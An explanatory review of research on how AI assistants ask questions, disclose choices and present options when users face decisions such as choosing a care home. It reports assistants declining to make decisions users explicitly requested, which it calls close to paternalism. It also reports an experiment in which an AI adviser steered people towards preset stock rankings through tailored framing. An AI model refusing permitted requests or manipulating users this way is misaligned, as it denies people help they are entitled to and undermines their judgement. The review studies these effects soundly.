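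Mowshowitz finds the two editions similar in philosophy and practice, but complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The passage on reflection has this weakness, because its example is a user who might regret sending an angry email, and almost everybody would agree that a word of caution is welcome there. A son who asks for the cheapest acceptable home, and might or might not regret it, would have been a better test. Another change slightly loosens the rules for agents by letting users explicitly switch off the duty to control and communicate side effects, which used to apply for every user.

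Mowshowitz contrasts the Model Spec's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its assistant, Claude, and thinks the difference has grown. A character-based approach probably works better in situations that no rule covers, since a good adviser doesn't need a rule to know that the mother's friends matter. However, it makes failures harder to establish. An outsider can check whether an assistant disclosed a surprising assumption, but people may disagree for a long time about whether a good adviser would have mentioned Home B.

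### Norms in proportion to the stakes

Most of these rules deal with gaps in a request. A request can also be clear but take too narrow a view of the problem. For example, a user may ask "Which care home?" when a visiting carer would be enough. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) proposes wording that developers could add to documents like the Model Spec to cover such cases. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how society might handle rapid advances in AI. The author calls the conclusions very tentative and says they come from a couple of days' work.

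In the draft, the assistant advises the user, who makes the decision. It should give her a recommendation if she wants one and has provided enough context. It should also help her see options she has missed, especially if she treats the decision as a choice between only two. For an unusually consequential decision, it may question whether she should be making it so quickly, alone, or with so little information. How readily it should raise something new depends on the stakes and on how receptive she is likely to be. As a rule of thumb, Forethought suggests considering whether she would thank the assistant for the new perspective, now or in hindsight.

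One of the worked examples concerns an aide to an American senator, who must recommend two or three of about a dozen health bills. The senator wants bills that can pass and will be popular in her state. The ideal reply picks some bills on those criteria, then separately mentions a bill on pandemic preparedness, which does badly on both but could matter enormously if another pandemic came. In QOC terms, the assistant has added a criterion and made clear that the senator did not ask for it. This is more honest than quietly moving the bill up the list, and more useful than leaving it at the bottom without comment.

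In another example, a senior executive at OpenAI is about to meet four teams that all want more computing power. The assistant first questions whether lobbying in a meeting is a good way to decide. The executive answers that there is no time for a long process, so the assistant drops the point. It recommends a meaningful increase for the team working on alignment, which tries to make models behave as people intend, and admits that its reasons are partly about the benefit to society. When the executive rejects the recommendation and wants help justifying a minimal allocation, the assistant disagrees once and then helps.

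The rule of thumb gives a sensible answer about the spare room, since the daughter would probably not thank the assistant for mentioning it. But the two parts of the test can conflict. People rushing a grave decision with their minds half made up may be the least receptive to alternatives even though they need them most. Under the draft, the assistant has more reason to speak as the stakes rise and the user's view narrows, but should hold back if the user would find the new perspective frustrating. The draft doesn't settle which consideration takes priority. The daughter might be irritated today by a question about her mother's friends and grateful for it in a year, and the assistant would have to predict both reactions from a few sentences.

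### How assistants score on supporting agency

Forethought also gave its scenarios to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In the most dramatic one, the head of an AI company must decide whether to pause development because of worrying test results. The assistants mostly analysed the strategic situation in great detail and rarely questioned how the decision was being made. The author had hoped they would suggest intermediate options, such as a 90-day pause with conditions for resuming. The evidence is one person's comparison of a few replies with their own answers, but it suggests that assistants in early 2026 still tended to accept the question as the user put it.

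Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test, *HUMANAGENCYBENCH*. They define human agency as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future by taking action, and measure six behaviours they expect to support it. For each behaviour, the language model GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 candidate messages from imaginary users, following instructions and examples the researchers had written by hand. It also scored the messages for quality. The researchers kept the best 2,000, sorted them into 500 clusters of similar messages and took the most typical one from each.

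Twenty assistants then replied to the messages. A second language model, o3, graded each reply out of ten, deducting points for specified faults. An assistant's score for a behaviour is its average grade over the 500 messages, as a percentage of the maximum. It is not the percentage of replies that showed the behaviour, because a reply that asks a question can still lose points if the question is vague.

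Each message in the tests for asking clarifying questions left out crucial information. The assistants averaged 12.8%, and twelve of the twenty scored under 10%. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest by far, at 66.9%, while GPT-4.1, Grok-3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each got about a third of the points. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score dropped after almost any addition to the message, even a word limit or a request to act as a helpful assistant.

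These scores show that the assistants seldom asked for missing information. An assistant that scored low may have guessed silently, stated its assumption clearly or even compared two care homes fairly. The reply that OpenAI recommends for the question about Rochester would presumably score badly too. Sturgeon and colleagues recognise that an assistant could guess or offer a range of material for the user to sort through, but they treat asking as generally better for her agency. They also point out that an experienced user may know that her request is ambiguous and still prefer the most useful single reply to a delay.

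A second set of messages tested whether assistants leave important decisions to the user. Each imaginary user wanted the assistant to make a major life decision, such as whether to quit a job, and promised to act on the answer. In early trials the assistants consistently declined, so the researchers added reasons for the assistant to decide, such as the user's stress. The typical assistant then expressed some hesitation but recommended a course of action.

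A third set tested whether assistants respect unusual values. The imaginary user cared a great deal about something seemingly arbitrary, such as palindromic numbers, and had to choose between that and a conventional benefit like money. An assistant did well if it accepted the user's priority and worked with it. This set comes closest in the benchmark to testing whether the user or the assistant decides how much each criterion counts.

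| | Leaving important decisions to the user | Respecting unusual values |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 60.7% | 23.3% |
| Meta's models | 30.3% | 56.2% |
| xAI's models | 21.4% | 50.2% |
| All 20 models | 38.7% | 41.6% |

The developer whose models were most willing to leave decisions to users also had the models most inclined to argue with users' criteria. The daughter faces two separate risks. One assistant might choose the home for her, while another might tell her the choice is hers but keep steering her back to staffing after she has explained that she cares more about the garden. Models from the same developer could also differ widely. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.8% on leaving decisions to the user, while GPT-4.1 scored 3.5%.

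A high score in the second test is probably not always desirable. The user in these messages has asked for a decision and given her reasons, so refusing her comes close to what Sunstein calls choice-requiring paternalism. Sturgeon and colleagues reply, in effect, that a life decision is too important for an assistant to make after a single message, when it knows too little. That is a good argument against deciding on so little information, but a weaker one against recommending an option alongside the alternatives.

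The researchers acknowledge that agency is a contested idea, and the people they paid to grade replies often disagreed about which ones support it. These 468 people graded 900 of the replies, and the researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between an individual's grades and the average of the other people's was only 0.32. Agreement between the automatic grader, o3, and the human average was 0.58 overall, and 0.72 for leaving important decisions to the user. This makes o3 a fair guide to the average opinion.

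The models are also old. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that the company removed GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT in February 2026 and scheduled o3's removal for August. The benchmark tested assistants from 2024 and 2025 in single exchanges. A current assistant that remembers the user may not need to ask who is paying the fees, so a low score on a test without memory would be weak evidence of how it treats her.

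### Plans that the user can interrupt

Newer products also let users intervene while the assistant is working. With GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, ChatGPT could show a plan at the start of a long answer, and the user could redirect it before it finished. OpenAI advertised this as a way to get closer to what people need "without additional turns". It also promoted GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its programming agent, as one that users can steer while it works.

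A plan of this kind falls between disclosing a choice and asking about it. If the plan for the care-home search mentions a fifteen-minute limit, the daughter can correct it before the assistant has compared any homes. This wastes much less work than discovering the limit afterwards. The plan also avoids the interruption that made designers abandon their records, because the assistant carries on if she does nothing. But she has to be watching, and a plan lists steps rather than alternatives, so "search within fifteen minutes" will catch her attention only if she already suspects that the best homes are farther away.

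Programming agents can rely on a setting instead of asking the user. In an example from the 2025 Model Spec, a user who has turned on automatic changes asks the assistant to fix a memory leak. The assistant edits the program directly and reports what it changed. OpenAI treats the setting as the user's agreement to this way of working. That seems reasonable for a memory leak, since the aim is clear and the user can inspect the change. But the setting is a poor basis for assuming that she has also agreed to a new database or a different way of storing passwords, which she may not have imagined when she turned it on.

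Other updates to ChatGPT point towards fewer interruptions. In 2026 OpenAI reduced unnecessary caveats in one model, then reduced closing teasers such as "If you want…" in the next update. Users probably welcomed both changes. But offers to show more homes are often phrased the same way as those teasers, so an assistant that uses fewer of them may also make fewer useful offers.

### What people say they want

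When researchers ask, people tend to want the options. In *Autonomy or Guidance*, Yasmin Wiesenfeld and Oded Nov studied how much guidance people want on health and money from a human expert and from an AI system. People preferred options with a recommendation from a human expert but only the options from an AI system, as described in the blog post *People want recommendations from human experts, but “just the facts” from AI*.

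"Just the facts" sounds more neutral than it is, because a list of options also steers the reader. People who decline an assistant's recommendation but accept its list have rejected only the most visible part of its influence. If the daughter doesn't want to hear which home the assistant prefers, she has even more need to know how it chose the three it shows her.

The preference may also be unstable. Wiesenfeld and Nov cite earlier research in which people were more likely to follow a human's advice than an AI system's, but the difference nearly disappeared when the AI system seemed human. Users might therefore be more willing to take a recommendation from an assistant with a name and a warm manner, even if its information about care homes were no better.

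*Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (2025) gives some idea of why people like to see everything at once. Participants used different tools to prepare for a negotiation, and some preferred a plain handbook to interactive guidance from an AI coach because they wanted to control what they read, when and at what pace. One compared the difference to having a printed map instead of Google Maps. They did not reject AI altogether, and some deliberately used it to generate choices they could judge for themselves.

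This counts against an assistant that asks one question after another and reveals the homes only at the end. Each question may be sensible, but the daughter can't see how many are left or what her answers have excluded. A rough map at the start, with a few homes in each town, would help her direct the search. However, the participants had a reason to read a handbook because they were trying to learn a skill, and people who want somebody to book a hotel don't have that reason.

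People also distinguish between taking advice from an assistant and letting it act. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants judged AI advisers whose recommendations and reasons matched their own measured values to different degrees. They did not always need an adviser to recommend the option those values favoured. But when they considered the same advisers for tasks with more autonomy, their preferences weakened and more of them chose no adviser, even when one agreed with them in both its decisions and its reasons.

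If people can value an adviser whose conclusion differs from their own, that is a reason for an assistant to show its criteria as well as its pick. The daughter may then find that it gives the criteria the same weight she does but rated Home A's staff differently. She may also find that it chose the home she wanted for reasons she doesn't share, which would be useful to know before she lets it arrange anything else.

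### Why people may not use what they ask for

*People want recommendations from human experts, but “just the facts” from AI* quotes Wiesenfeld and Nov on a difficulty with their own result. Their participants overwhelmingly preferred designs that preserve their agency, yet many people still use AI agents that make decisions for them.

People may say they want to see all the options partly because, when the question is hypothetical, they don't have to read them and are thinking of one decision rather than dozens in an afternoon. When an answer does take more of their time, they seem to mind. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that some ChatGPT settings spend on reasoning before they answer, because it had observed that users prefer faster responses.

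The tasks may differ too. Wiesenfeld and Nov asked about health and money, where most people would want a say. The same people may, without contradiction, want to see the treatments for a heart condition but not the possible names for a file when an agent renames it.

However, people's use of these assistants doesn't prove that they prefer them, and it isn't a reason to dismiss their survey answers. A person who lets an agent build a website has accepted the convenience, but she can't have accepted choices that she doesn't know it made. She may never have been offered an assistant that laid out the three most important choices and settled the rest. Even her satisfaction is weak evidence of what she prefers, as the model by Banchio and colleagues showed. To find out, researchers would have to let her try both kinds of assistant on a task she cares about, then show her what each had decided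 for her.

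## Experiments on assistants that ask before they answer

Researchers have begun to make part of this comparison. They compare the results people get when an assistant asks questions first with those they get when it starts work immediately.

### How people feel about being asked

For *Follow-Up Questions Improve Documents Generated by Large Language Models*, Tix (2024) built a website that wrote letters, memos and short reports. Visitors described the document they wanted, and a language model picked out what was ambiguous or might need more thought and asked three questions about it. The site then wrote one document from the request and the answers and another from the request alone, and showed them side by side in random order.

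The 65 participants made 71 such comparisons, for requests that ranged from a notice to parents about a robotics club to a divorce letter for a cat. They preferred the document that used their answers in 41 cases and the other one in 25, with no preference in five. In 36 cases, people went on to improve one or both documents with further instructions. In this smaller group, they preferred the document that used their answers by 18 to 13. That difference is no longer statistically significant, although the share of those with a preference who chose this document is similar (58%, compared with 62% overall). Tix also asked which document was more useful as it stood. The one that used the answers led by 40 to 22 before the changes, but only by 13 to 12 after them. People who are willing to revise may therefore get much of the benefit of the questions without answering any.

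The comparison was also biased towards the document that used participants' answers. Only that document's prompt included an instruction to add "creative original insights". Participants had just answered three questions, so they could easily tell which document ignored their answers. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and an early Gemini, which are long out of date.

Participants' opinions of the questions are more informative. Only a minority found them annoying, and 74% agreed that answering had made them think about their request in new ways. One wrote that the questions would be valuable even to someone writing the letter without AI. In an earlier pilot, people had seen little point in questions about their name or employer, which they could easily have filled in afterwards. A good question seems to help the user as well as the assistant, at least when it concerns something the user hasn't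 already settled.

Questions may matter more in medicine, because patients often don't know which details are relevant. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which language models assessed written medical cases accurately. When members of the public acted out the same cases with the same models, performance fell by more than half, to the level of people who had no model, because the models didn't get the information they needed.

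Sayres and colleagues at Google Research first tried several designs in interviews. Eight of ten people with unexplained symptoms preferred an assistant that asked questions for at least four turns before it answered. One said it was more like talking to a doctor. In the next round, the assistant gave long answers with questions in the middle or at the end. Only one participant in ten answered the questions directly. Others overlooked them or thought they were rhetorical.

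*Towards better health conversations*, a Google blog post by Schaekermann and Sayres (2025), describes Wayfinding AI, an assistant that asks up to three questions per turn and also gives the best answer it can from what it knows so far. The researchers put the questions in one column and the answer in another. Users don't have to wait for information, and anyone who is tired of questions can stop.

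In the final study, 130 people each discussed a health question of their own with both Wayfinding AI and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model it was built on, in random order. They found Wayfinding AI more helpful, better at understanding their goal and better tailored to their situation. Conversations about the cause of symptoms averaged 4.96 turns with Wayfinding AI and 3.29 with Gemini. Conversations on other health topics did not differ significantly in length.

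However, participants were neutral about which assistant they would rather use next time and which was easier or more efficient, even though they had rated one better in several other ways. The two assistants also looked different on the screen, so the layout may account for some of the preference. The researchers measured participants' impressions, not whether the answers were correct or whether people went on to seek the right care.

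### A coding agent that uses QOC

*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) measured something closer to understanding. Aporia is a prototype that applies the QOC notation to a coding agent, an assistant that can change a whole program by itself. The programmer enters a goal, and Aporia asks yes/no questions about the design, five at a time. For each question, it gives arguments for both answers and links to the relevant code. Yes and no are the options, and the arguments serve as the criteria.

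Each answer goes into a "Decision Bank", a list that the programmer can edit at any time and add to without waiting for a question. Aporia also writes tests for every decision to check whether the finished program follows it. It changes the program only when the programmer clicks a button.

The paper illustrates this with Nikos, a fictional programmer who runs a website for choosing conference papers and wants to restrict who can see what. Aporia asks whether to hide the reviewers' identities from the authors. Nikos says yes, and the question reminds him that he also wants to hide the authors from the reviewers, so he adds a comment. An ordinary agent might have written a long plan that mentioned hiding the reviewers' names, and Nikos could easily have approved it without noticing that there was anything to decide about the authors' names.

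Six professional programmers and eight students tried Aporia on a website like this one. Each did one 25-minute task with Aporia and another with Claude Code, a widely used coding agent. Both ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, so any difference should come from how they worked with the programmer. One task was to control who could see which parts of a paper, and the other was to suggest reviewers for it. Both tasks involved many decisions that reasonable people could make differently.

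Without looking at the code, the programmers then had to describe the rules they had implemented. The researchers compared each description with what the program actually did. For example, one programmer wrote that people unconnected with a paper could see nothing, but the program let them open the PDF.

Programmers described 10 or 11 rules on average with either tool. With Aporia, 4.7% of those rules did not match the program, compared with 12.1% with Claude Code. That is about one false belief for every two programmers with Aporia, and five for every four with Claude Code. The numbers are small, but a programmer who wrongly believes that a document is private has no reason to restrict access to it.

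Aporia could have produced this result in two ways. Answering the questions may have given the programmers a better idea of their own design, or the tests may have made the agent follow their decisions more closely. The comparison can't separate these effects, because changing either the programmer's belief or the program would remove a mismatch. An assistant that only asked questions might therefore achieve less. The measure also doesn't cover how good the decisions were, so someone who made poor choices and remembered them all would have scored perfectly.

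Participants made about three times as many decisions with Aporia as with Claude Code. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because every "yes" counted as a decision, even if the participant gave it without thinking. Still, nine programmers said the questions raised points they had not considered, and one estimated that they would otherwise have missed at least five decisions.

With Claude Code, some of these points came up only in the survey afterwards. Seven programmers began to doubt their design when they had to describe it. One realised they had approved the plan without thinking about what each person should see before and after a paper was submitted. The researchers did not observe such doubts with Aporia.

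The extra decisions did not measurably increase participants' effort. They rated mental demand at 2.50 with Aporia and 2.43 with Claude Code, and no other workload measure differed significantly either. With only 14 people, the study could have missed a moderate difference. The gas-jet designers, by contrast, talked about QOC more than about anything else. Aporia's users never had to decide whether something was an option or a criterion, because the agent classified it for them and they only had to answer.

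*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports an experiment with a harder test of whether people understood their programs. Some people built a web application with an agent that wrote the code, while others used a chatbot and wrote the code themselves. Everyone then answered questions about their own code and had to extend it without the agent. The agent made people more productive, but they understood their code less well. Aporia's users did not take a test like this, so they may have known their program's rules without understanding how it worked or being able to change it themselves.

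### What went wrong with Aporia

Four programmers found some of the questions irrelevant, and one called them "too detailed" at one point and "too obvious" at another. An agent that has to come up with five questions at a time will probably produce a few that are correct but useless.

Another programmer admitted clicking "yes" on some questions without much thought. OpenAI's Model Spec warns about the same habit in people who have to confirm every small action. The programmer also added a rule excluding reviewers who had mentored or funded a paper's authors, although the website had no data on mentors or funding.

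The yes/no format probably makes this worse. Kasibatla and colleagues chose it because people in their pilot studies found it tiring to write out every answer, but it allows only one proposal at a time, and agreeing is the quickest way to get to the next one. It also has no place for a third option, so Nikos had to supply one in a comment. *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) describes letting people pick from a list of ways the program could behave instead. They answered more accurately than people who judged concrete examples one by one. The system uses formal logic to work out the choices, which helps ensure that they really differ. Nobody seems to have compared such lists with Aporia's questions.

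Eleven of the 14 programmers did not always look at the tests, and they rated them 3.3 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 4.4 for the Decision Bank. Kasibatla and colleagues think the bank scored higher because people can skim it. Some programmers used the test titles as reminders of what to try by hand, without reading the code. The daughter would probably treat a reply about care homes similarly, reading a list of six decisions and skipping the pages of evidence behind them.

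Other participants found Aporia rigid. Three had trouble changing direction after they had started, and two preferred the smoother flow of an ordinary agent. This rigidity resembles the premature commitment that Sutcliffe and Ryan noticed, but it is partly due to the prototype's lack of free-form chat. Many participants would use a tool like Aporia for critical work or when they were unsure what they wanted, and an ordinary agent for small edits. This agrees with the older finding that QOC helps most with problems people don't yet understand well.

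Kasibatla and colleagues also point out that the agent may fail to ask the question that matters. Their remedy is to let programmers add their own decisions, but this works only for people who notice that a question is missing. Someone who has just answered 20 sensible questions could easily assume the agent has covered everything important.

### Two questions and a planted error

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether answering questions makes people less careful with what comes next. They recruited 180 people online and gave each person three of six everyday tasks, such as renting a flat in Chicago, planning a night in New York or buying a smart lock.

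Every task had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with an open preference. For the lock, one part required installation within a week but left open who would install it. Half of the participants received the assistant's answer straight away, and the other half first answered questions about two of the three parts.

Each question presented a trade-off. People could fit the lock themselves and have to deal with the door if it stuck, or they could pay someone to come and do it.

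The assistant then gave an answer of about 200 words, with a paragraph for each part. Each person saw three answers. One met every requirement, and the other two each broke one requirement but respected any preference the person had expressed. For example, the assistant might recommend a lock that the buyer could install alone, as requested, but mention that a bracket would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements appeared beside the conversation, so participants could find the error without outside knowledge. They could accept the answer, or mark the paragraphs they wanted changed and write a request.

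People who had answered questions accepted 60% of all answers unchanged, compared with 46% in the other group. They accepted 52% of flawed answers unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group. They also spent less time reviewing each answer, an average of 55.0 seconds instead of 80.7.

They were also more satisfied, with an average rating of 5.3 out of 7 instead of 4.9. They felt that the assistant understood them better and saw less need to double-check its answers. A company that trained its assistant on satisfaction ratings would have reason to keep the questions and might never learn about the locks that arrived late.

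The results for flawed answers depended heavily on where the error was:

| Flawed answers | No questions | Error in a part asked about | Error in the part not asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged | 39% | 60% | 43% |
| Participant's request named the error | 38% | 23% | 37% |
| Participant later reported noticing it | 50% | 37% | 43% |

When the error was in the part that no question had covered, people accepted the answer and named the error about as often as those who had answered no questions. Nearly all of the extra acceptance came from the parts that the questions had covered. Zheng and colleagues found that the difference between the last two columns was significant for accepting the answer and for naming the error, but not for noticing it.

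Suppose the daughter's request mentions that she can drive for at most twenty minutes. The assistant asks whether she would prefer a home in the town centre or a quieter one on the outskirts, and she chooses the quieter one. It then recommends a quiet home with a large garden, thirty-five minutes away. She will probably check that the home is quiet, because they discussed that. She may assume the drive is settled too, since it also depends on location, although the assistant never asked about it.

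### Less checking or a better answer?

The higher acceptance is partly good news. The assistant tailored its answers to the preferences people had expressed, while the group that wasn't asked questions got one of the two options at random. Some people in that group must have asked for changes simply because they wanted somebody else to fit the lock. People requested a different option after 19% of the answers in that group, compared with 11% in the group that was asked questions, so the questions saved people some revising.

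People also did not get worse overall at telling good answers from bad ones. When the assistant asked no questions, they accepted 61% of the sound answers and 39% of the flawed ones, a gap of 22 percentage points. When it asked questions, they accepted more of both, 76% and 52%, a gap of 24 points. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often the assistant is wrong. Two thirds of the answers in this experiment contained a planted error, presumably far more than most users meet in tasks this simple. If nearly all answers are sound, accepting more of them mainly saves time.

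The evidence that questions make people miss errors is weaker than the evidence on acceptance. Participants named the planted error in 30% of the flawed answers when the assistant asked questions first and in 38% when it did not, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nor was the difference in how many later reported noticing the error, which was 40% with questions and 50% without. These reports are also unreliable because participants gave them after the researchers had explained each error, when they could easily believe they had already noticed it.

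The shorter review time could also reflect familiarity with the topic rather than less careful checking. The clock started only when the answer arrived, so it left out the time spent on the questions, and by then people had already thought about two of the three parts. But familiarity alone doesn't explain why they let more errors through in exactly those two parts.

Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations for that. The first comes from research on conversation, where people use questions and answers to establish that they have understood each other. Once the assistant has asked about the installation and used the reply, the user feels that the whole installation is settled, including the delivery date, which nobody discussed. The second is that people read a paragraph less critically when it is built around their own choice, because it looks well considered. The experiment can't separate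 the two explanations, because the parts with questions also had tailored answers.

An experiment on investment advice suggests that tailoring arguments to people can influence them even when the assistant asks no clarifying questions. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) asked 240 people to rank three similarly promising pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI adviser, and rank them again. The adviser always argued for a ranking the researchers had set in advance. For some participants, it framed its arguments around their circumstances and values, while the recommendation and the evidence stayed the same.

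With this framing, 59.2% of people reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% without it, and they tended to move their ranking further towards the adviser's. But they did not rate the adviser as more correct or trustworthy. Trust in the assistant also did not differ significantly between Zheng's two groups, although one accepted many more answers. In both experiments, a survey about trust would not have detected the difference in behaviour.

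If tailoring is the main reason people check less, dropping the questions won't make them check more. An assistant that remembers a year of conversations with the daughter could write an equally well-fitting paragraph without asking her anything, and she might check it just as little. She would also lose the chance to correct its assumptions about her. The result therefore supports checking tailored answers more than it supports making the assistant ask less.

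People may also check more carefully when the decision is real. Nobody in Zheng's experiment had to use the lock, and participants earned £3 for about 17 minutes, plus a small bonus for careful answers.

### Why both experiments can be right

Aporia's questions left programmers with a more accurate picture of their work, while Zheng's questions made people more willing to accept flawed answers. These results are compatible because the experiments measured different things. Kasibatla and colleagues tested whether people knew what their program did, and Zheng and colleagues tested whether people caught a broken requirement that the questions had not mentioned. A buyer can remember that she chose to install the lock herself and still overlook the delivery date. Aporia's users might also have overlooked planted errors, but Kasibatla and colleagues did not plant any.

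The tasks also left people with different work. The programmers began with a vague goal and had to invent the rules, so a good question could give them an idea they lacked. Zheng's participants had all their requirements from the start, and their main job was to compare a short text with a list. A question about their preferences helped little with that and may have made the comparison seem less necessary. Choosing a care home involves both kinds of work, because the daughter has to find out what she wants and then check that the home provides it.

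*I'm Not Reading All of That* (2026), a study of engineers working with the coding agent Cline, suggests that attention drops between planning and execution. Participants put most of their effort into planning, when they answered the agent's clarifying questions meticulously. During execution, the amount of text overwhelmed them and they disengaged. Aporia asks most of its questions during planning, when people are paying attention, while Zheng and colleagues measured what people do during execution.

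The number of questions may matter as well. Aporia kept producing new ones, and one programmer, who would have stopped after five or six, took this as a sign that there was more to think about. Two questions about a three-part task could give the opposite impression, that the assistant has enough information. This is a guess, since neither study varied the number of questions. A long series of questions also has drawbacks. The programmers had 25 minutes and a task full of open decisions, but someone buying earbuds would probably have given up by the tenth question.

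Finally, Aporia kept a lasting record of decisions in its Decision Bank. Programmers went back to it to look for conflicts or remind themselves what they had agreed to, and one reviewed it decision by decision while waiting for the code. In Zheng's experiment, the assistant used people's answers to shape its reply but did not turn them into a checklist. Even a visible list is not enough by itself, because Zheng's participants had the requirements on the screen and still accepted many replies that broke them.

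Aporia also ran its tests automatically, so part of the checking did not depend on anyone paying attention. This protects against an agent that forgets a decision, but not against one that misunderstands it, because the same misunderstanding can end up in both the program and the test. The prototype sometimes found faults in its own tests but left them unfixed to preserve what the programmer had wanted. Kasibatla and colleagues suggest that it should ask a new question when it finds such a fault.

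Zheng and colleagues propose something similar for everyday assistants. An assistant can identify which parts of its answer it asked the user about, so it could recheck those parts before replying. These are the parts she is least likely to check herself. Afterwards, it could also ask her to compare a specific recommendation with a specific requirement. Zheng and colleagues warn against simply marking a topic as "covered", because that might make her even less likely to check it.

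A short list at the end of the reply could help the daughter check the assistant's choice. It would repeat each of her requirements and preferences, including those the assistant never asked about, next to the fact that is supposed to satisfy it. She could hardly miss "thirty-five minutes" beside "at most twenty minutes' drive". But the list would help only if its facts were right. In Zheng's pilot study, six of 21 people spotted a broken requirement, and only one spotted a factual error, although they had access to the source that contradicted it. If the assistant wrote "eighteen minutes" by mistake, the daughter would probably not notice until her first visit.

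## Experiments on assistants that show several options or criteria

An assistant can also do the work first and then show users what else it could have done. Seeing the alternatives may help them make a better decision, understand the choice, or feel more in control. Each of these can happen without the others, so users may like a design that doesn't improve their decisions.

### Alternatives at critical points in a program

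A language model writes code in small pieces called tokens. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, but the programmer normally sees only the one it picks. *HiLDe* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming assistant that also shows some of the alternatives. The assistant highlights a few critical points in the code, and the programmer can open one to see the alternatives there, read a note on the difference they would make, and swap one in.

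The difficult part is deciding what to highlight. HiLDe uses a second model to rate how much each alternative would matter, and uses these ratings to highlight the points where a different choice would change how the program behaves. Highlighting every point where the model's confidence was low would mark trivial choices, such as a variable's name, and miss places where the model used a popular but unsafe function with high confidence.

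Eighteen people, mostly students, each did two short tasks with HiLDe and two with an ordinary assistant. The ordinary assistant ran on the same model and offered up to five complete versions of the code, but without highlights or notes. Few participants knew much about security, and the researchers chose tasks in which the model tends to write insecure code.

| Average | HiLDe | Ordinary assistant |
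|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities | 2.67 | 3.89 |
| Seconds before accepting a suggestion | 76 | 36 |
| Seconds per task | 515 | 396 |
| Feeling of control | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Confidence in the solution | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Mental demand | 2.0 | 1.9 |

The differences in vulnerabilities and in the time before accepting a suggestion were statistically significant. The difference in time per task was just short of significant, and the three ratings hardly differed. With HiLDe, people took about two minutes longer per task and wrote safer code, but they didn't feel more in control of it. They did exercise more control, since they made 71% of their 42 deliberate security repairs with HiLDe.

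Anaya González and colleagues write that people trusted AI-generated code more with HiLDe, but the averages they give are lower for HiLDe (3.39) than for the ordinary assistant (3.72). Lower trust would fit the comments of two participants, who were puzzled that the model's most likely suggestion was not the safest one.

The ordinary assistant's five versions sometimes made matters worse because they tended to resemble each other. Five people who kept seeing the same pattern concluded that it must be correct or standard. Every solution written with this assistant stored passwords insecurely. Similarly, if all three care homes on a list were near the daughter's house, she might wrongly conclude that everybody chooses a home near the family.

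HiLDe's users could also miss what its lists left out. One task was to make sure that a program opened only files in a permitted folder. With HiLDe, participants often picked an alternative that closed the most obvious loophole, but none closed a second one, links that lead out of the folder. One person using the ordinary assistant closed it after reading the documentation.

### Several analyses in place of one

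A teacher asks an agent what aquarium tickets would cost for 50 children and six adults, and checks the agent's price against the website. On the day of the trip there is a surcharge, which the agent missed because it had assumed that all the children lived in the state. Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) use this story in *Agentic Path Maps* to distinguish an answer that satisfies the request as written from one that suits the person who made it. Making the agent more accurate would not have helped, since its price was correct for in-state children.

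Researchers proposed letting the agent finish without interruptions and then showing the alternatives it did not pursue. They tested this on 48 people who knew some statistics but were not expert analysts. Each person considered two questions, such as whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs. Defensible analyses of the same data gave answers ranging from positive to negative.

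For one question, participants saw a single analysis, which was always the lowest or the highest result. For the other they saw either three analyses or nine, including both extremes and the median. They stated what they believed before and after. The researchers then calculated how much weight people gave to an extreme result:

Weight of advice = (final belief − initial belief) / (displayed result − initial belief).

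When people saw several analyses, the weight they gave a result was 0.28 lower, where a weight of 0.4 means that someone who started at 0 and saw a result of 10 moved to 4. Their final beliefs were also closer to the median. They spent 138 seconds longer on the results and found the material more complex (by 0.67 points on a nine-point scale) and its presentation more taxing (by 0.41 points). Two thirds still preferred to see several analyses.

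Nobody knows which analysis is right, so ending up closer to the median doesn't show that people's beliefs were more accurate. The comparison also favoured the longer display, because the single analysis was always extreme. If the agent had shown one typical result, people might have ended up just as close to the median without the extra two minutes.

The contradictory results also didn't make people much less certain. The range of answers they considered plausible grew by only about 2% of the scale's length, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Five participants said they had settled on the median, and one had picked the analysis that best matched an earlier belief. The daughter could similarly treat a list of homes as support for the one she already favoured.

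People rarely thought of alternatives by themselves. When asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 participants named a specific variable or statistical model that the agent could have used instead. A user who reads only that the agent adjusted for age is therefore unlikely to think of what else it might have adjusted for.

It is still unclear whether to show three analyses or nine. Showing nine seemed to reduce people's reliance on extreme results slightly more than showing three, but the difference was too uncertain to justify a display three times as long.

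### Learning what to want

Seeing two homes side by side helps the daughter only if she knows which differences matter. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue that developers tend to build assistants for experts, who already know what they want and will say so when asked. Other users have to form their preferences during the conversation, and asking them a question is often the wrong way to help.

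Saracay and colleagues borrow a distinction from economics between three kinds of product feature. People can immediately state a preference about a search feature, such as price. They need to see examples of an experience feature before they know what they like. They need an explanation of a credence feature, such as the difference between viscose and lyocell fabric, before they can state a preference. For a care home, the fee would be a search feature and the atmosphere an experience feature. The number of carers on duty at night is probably a credence feature, at least for a family that has never had to think about it.

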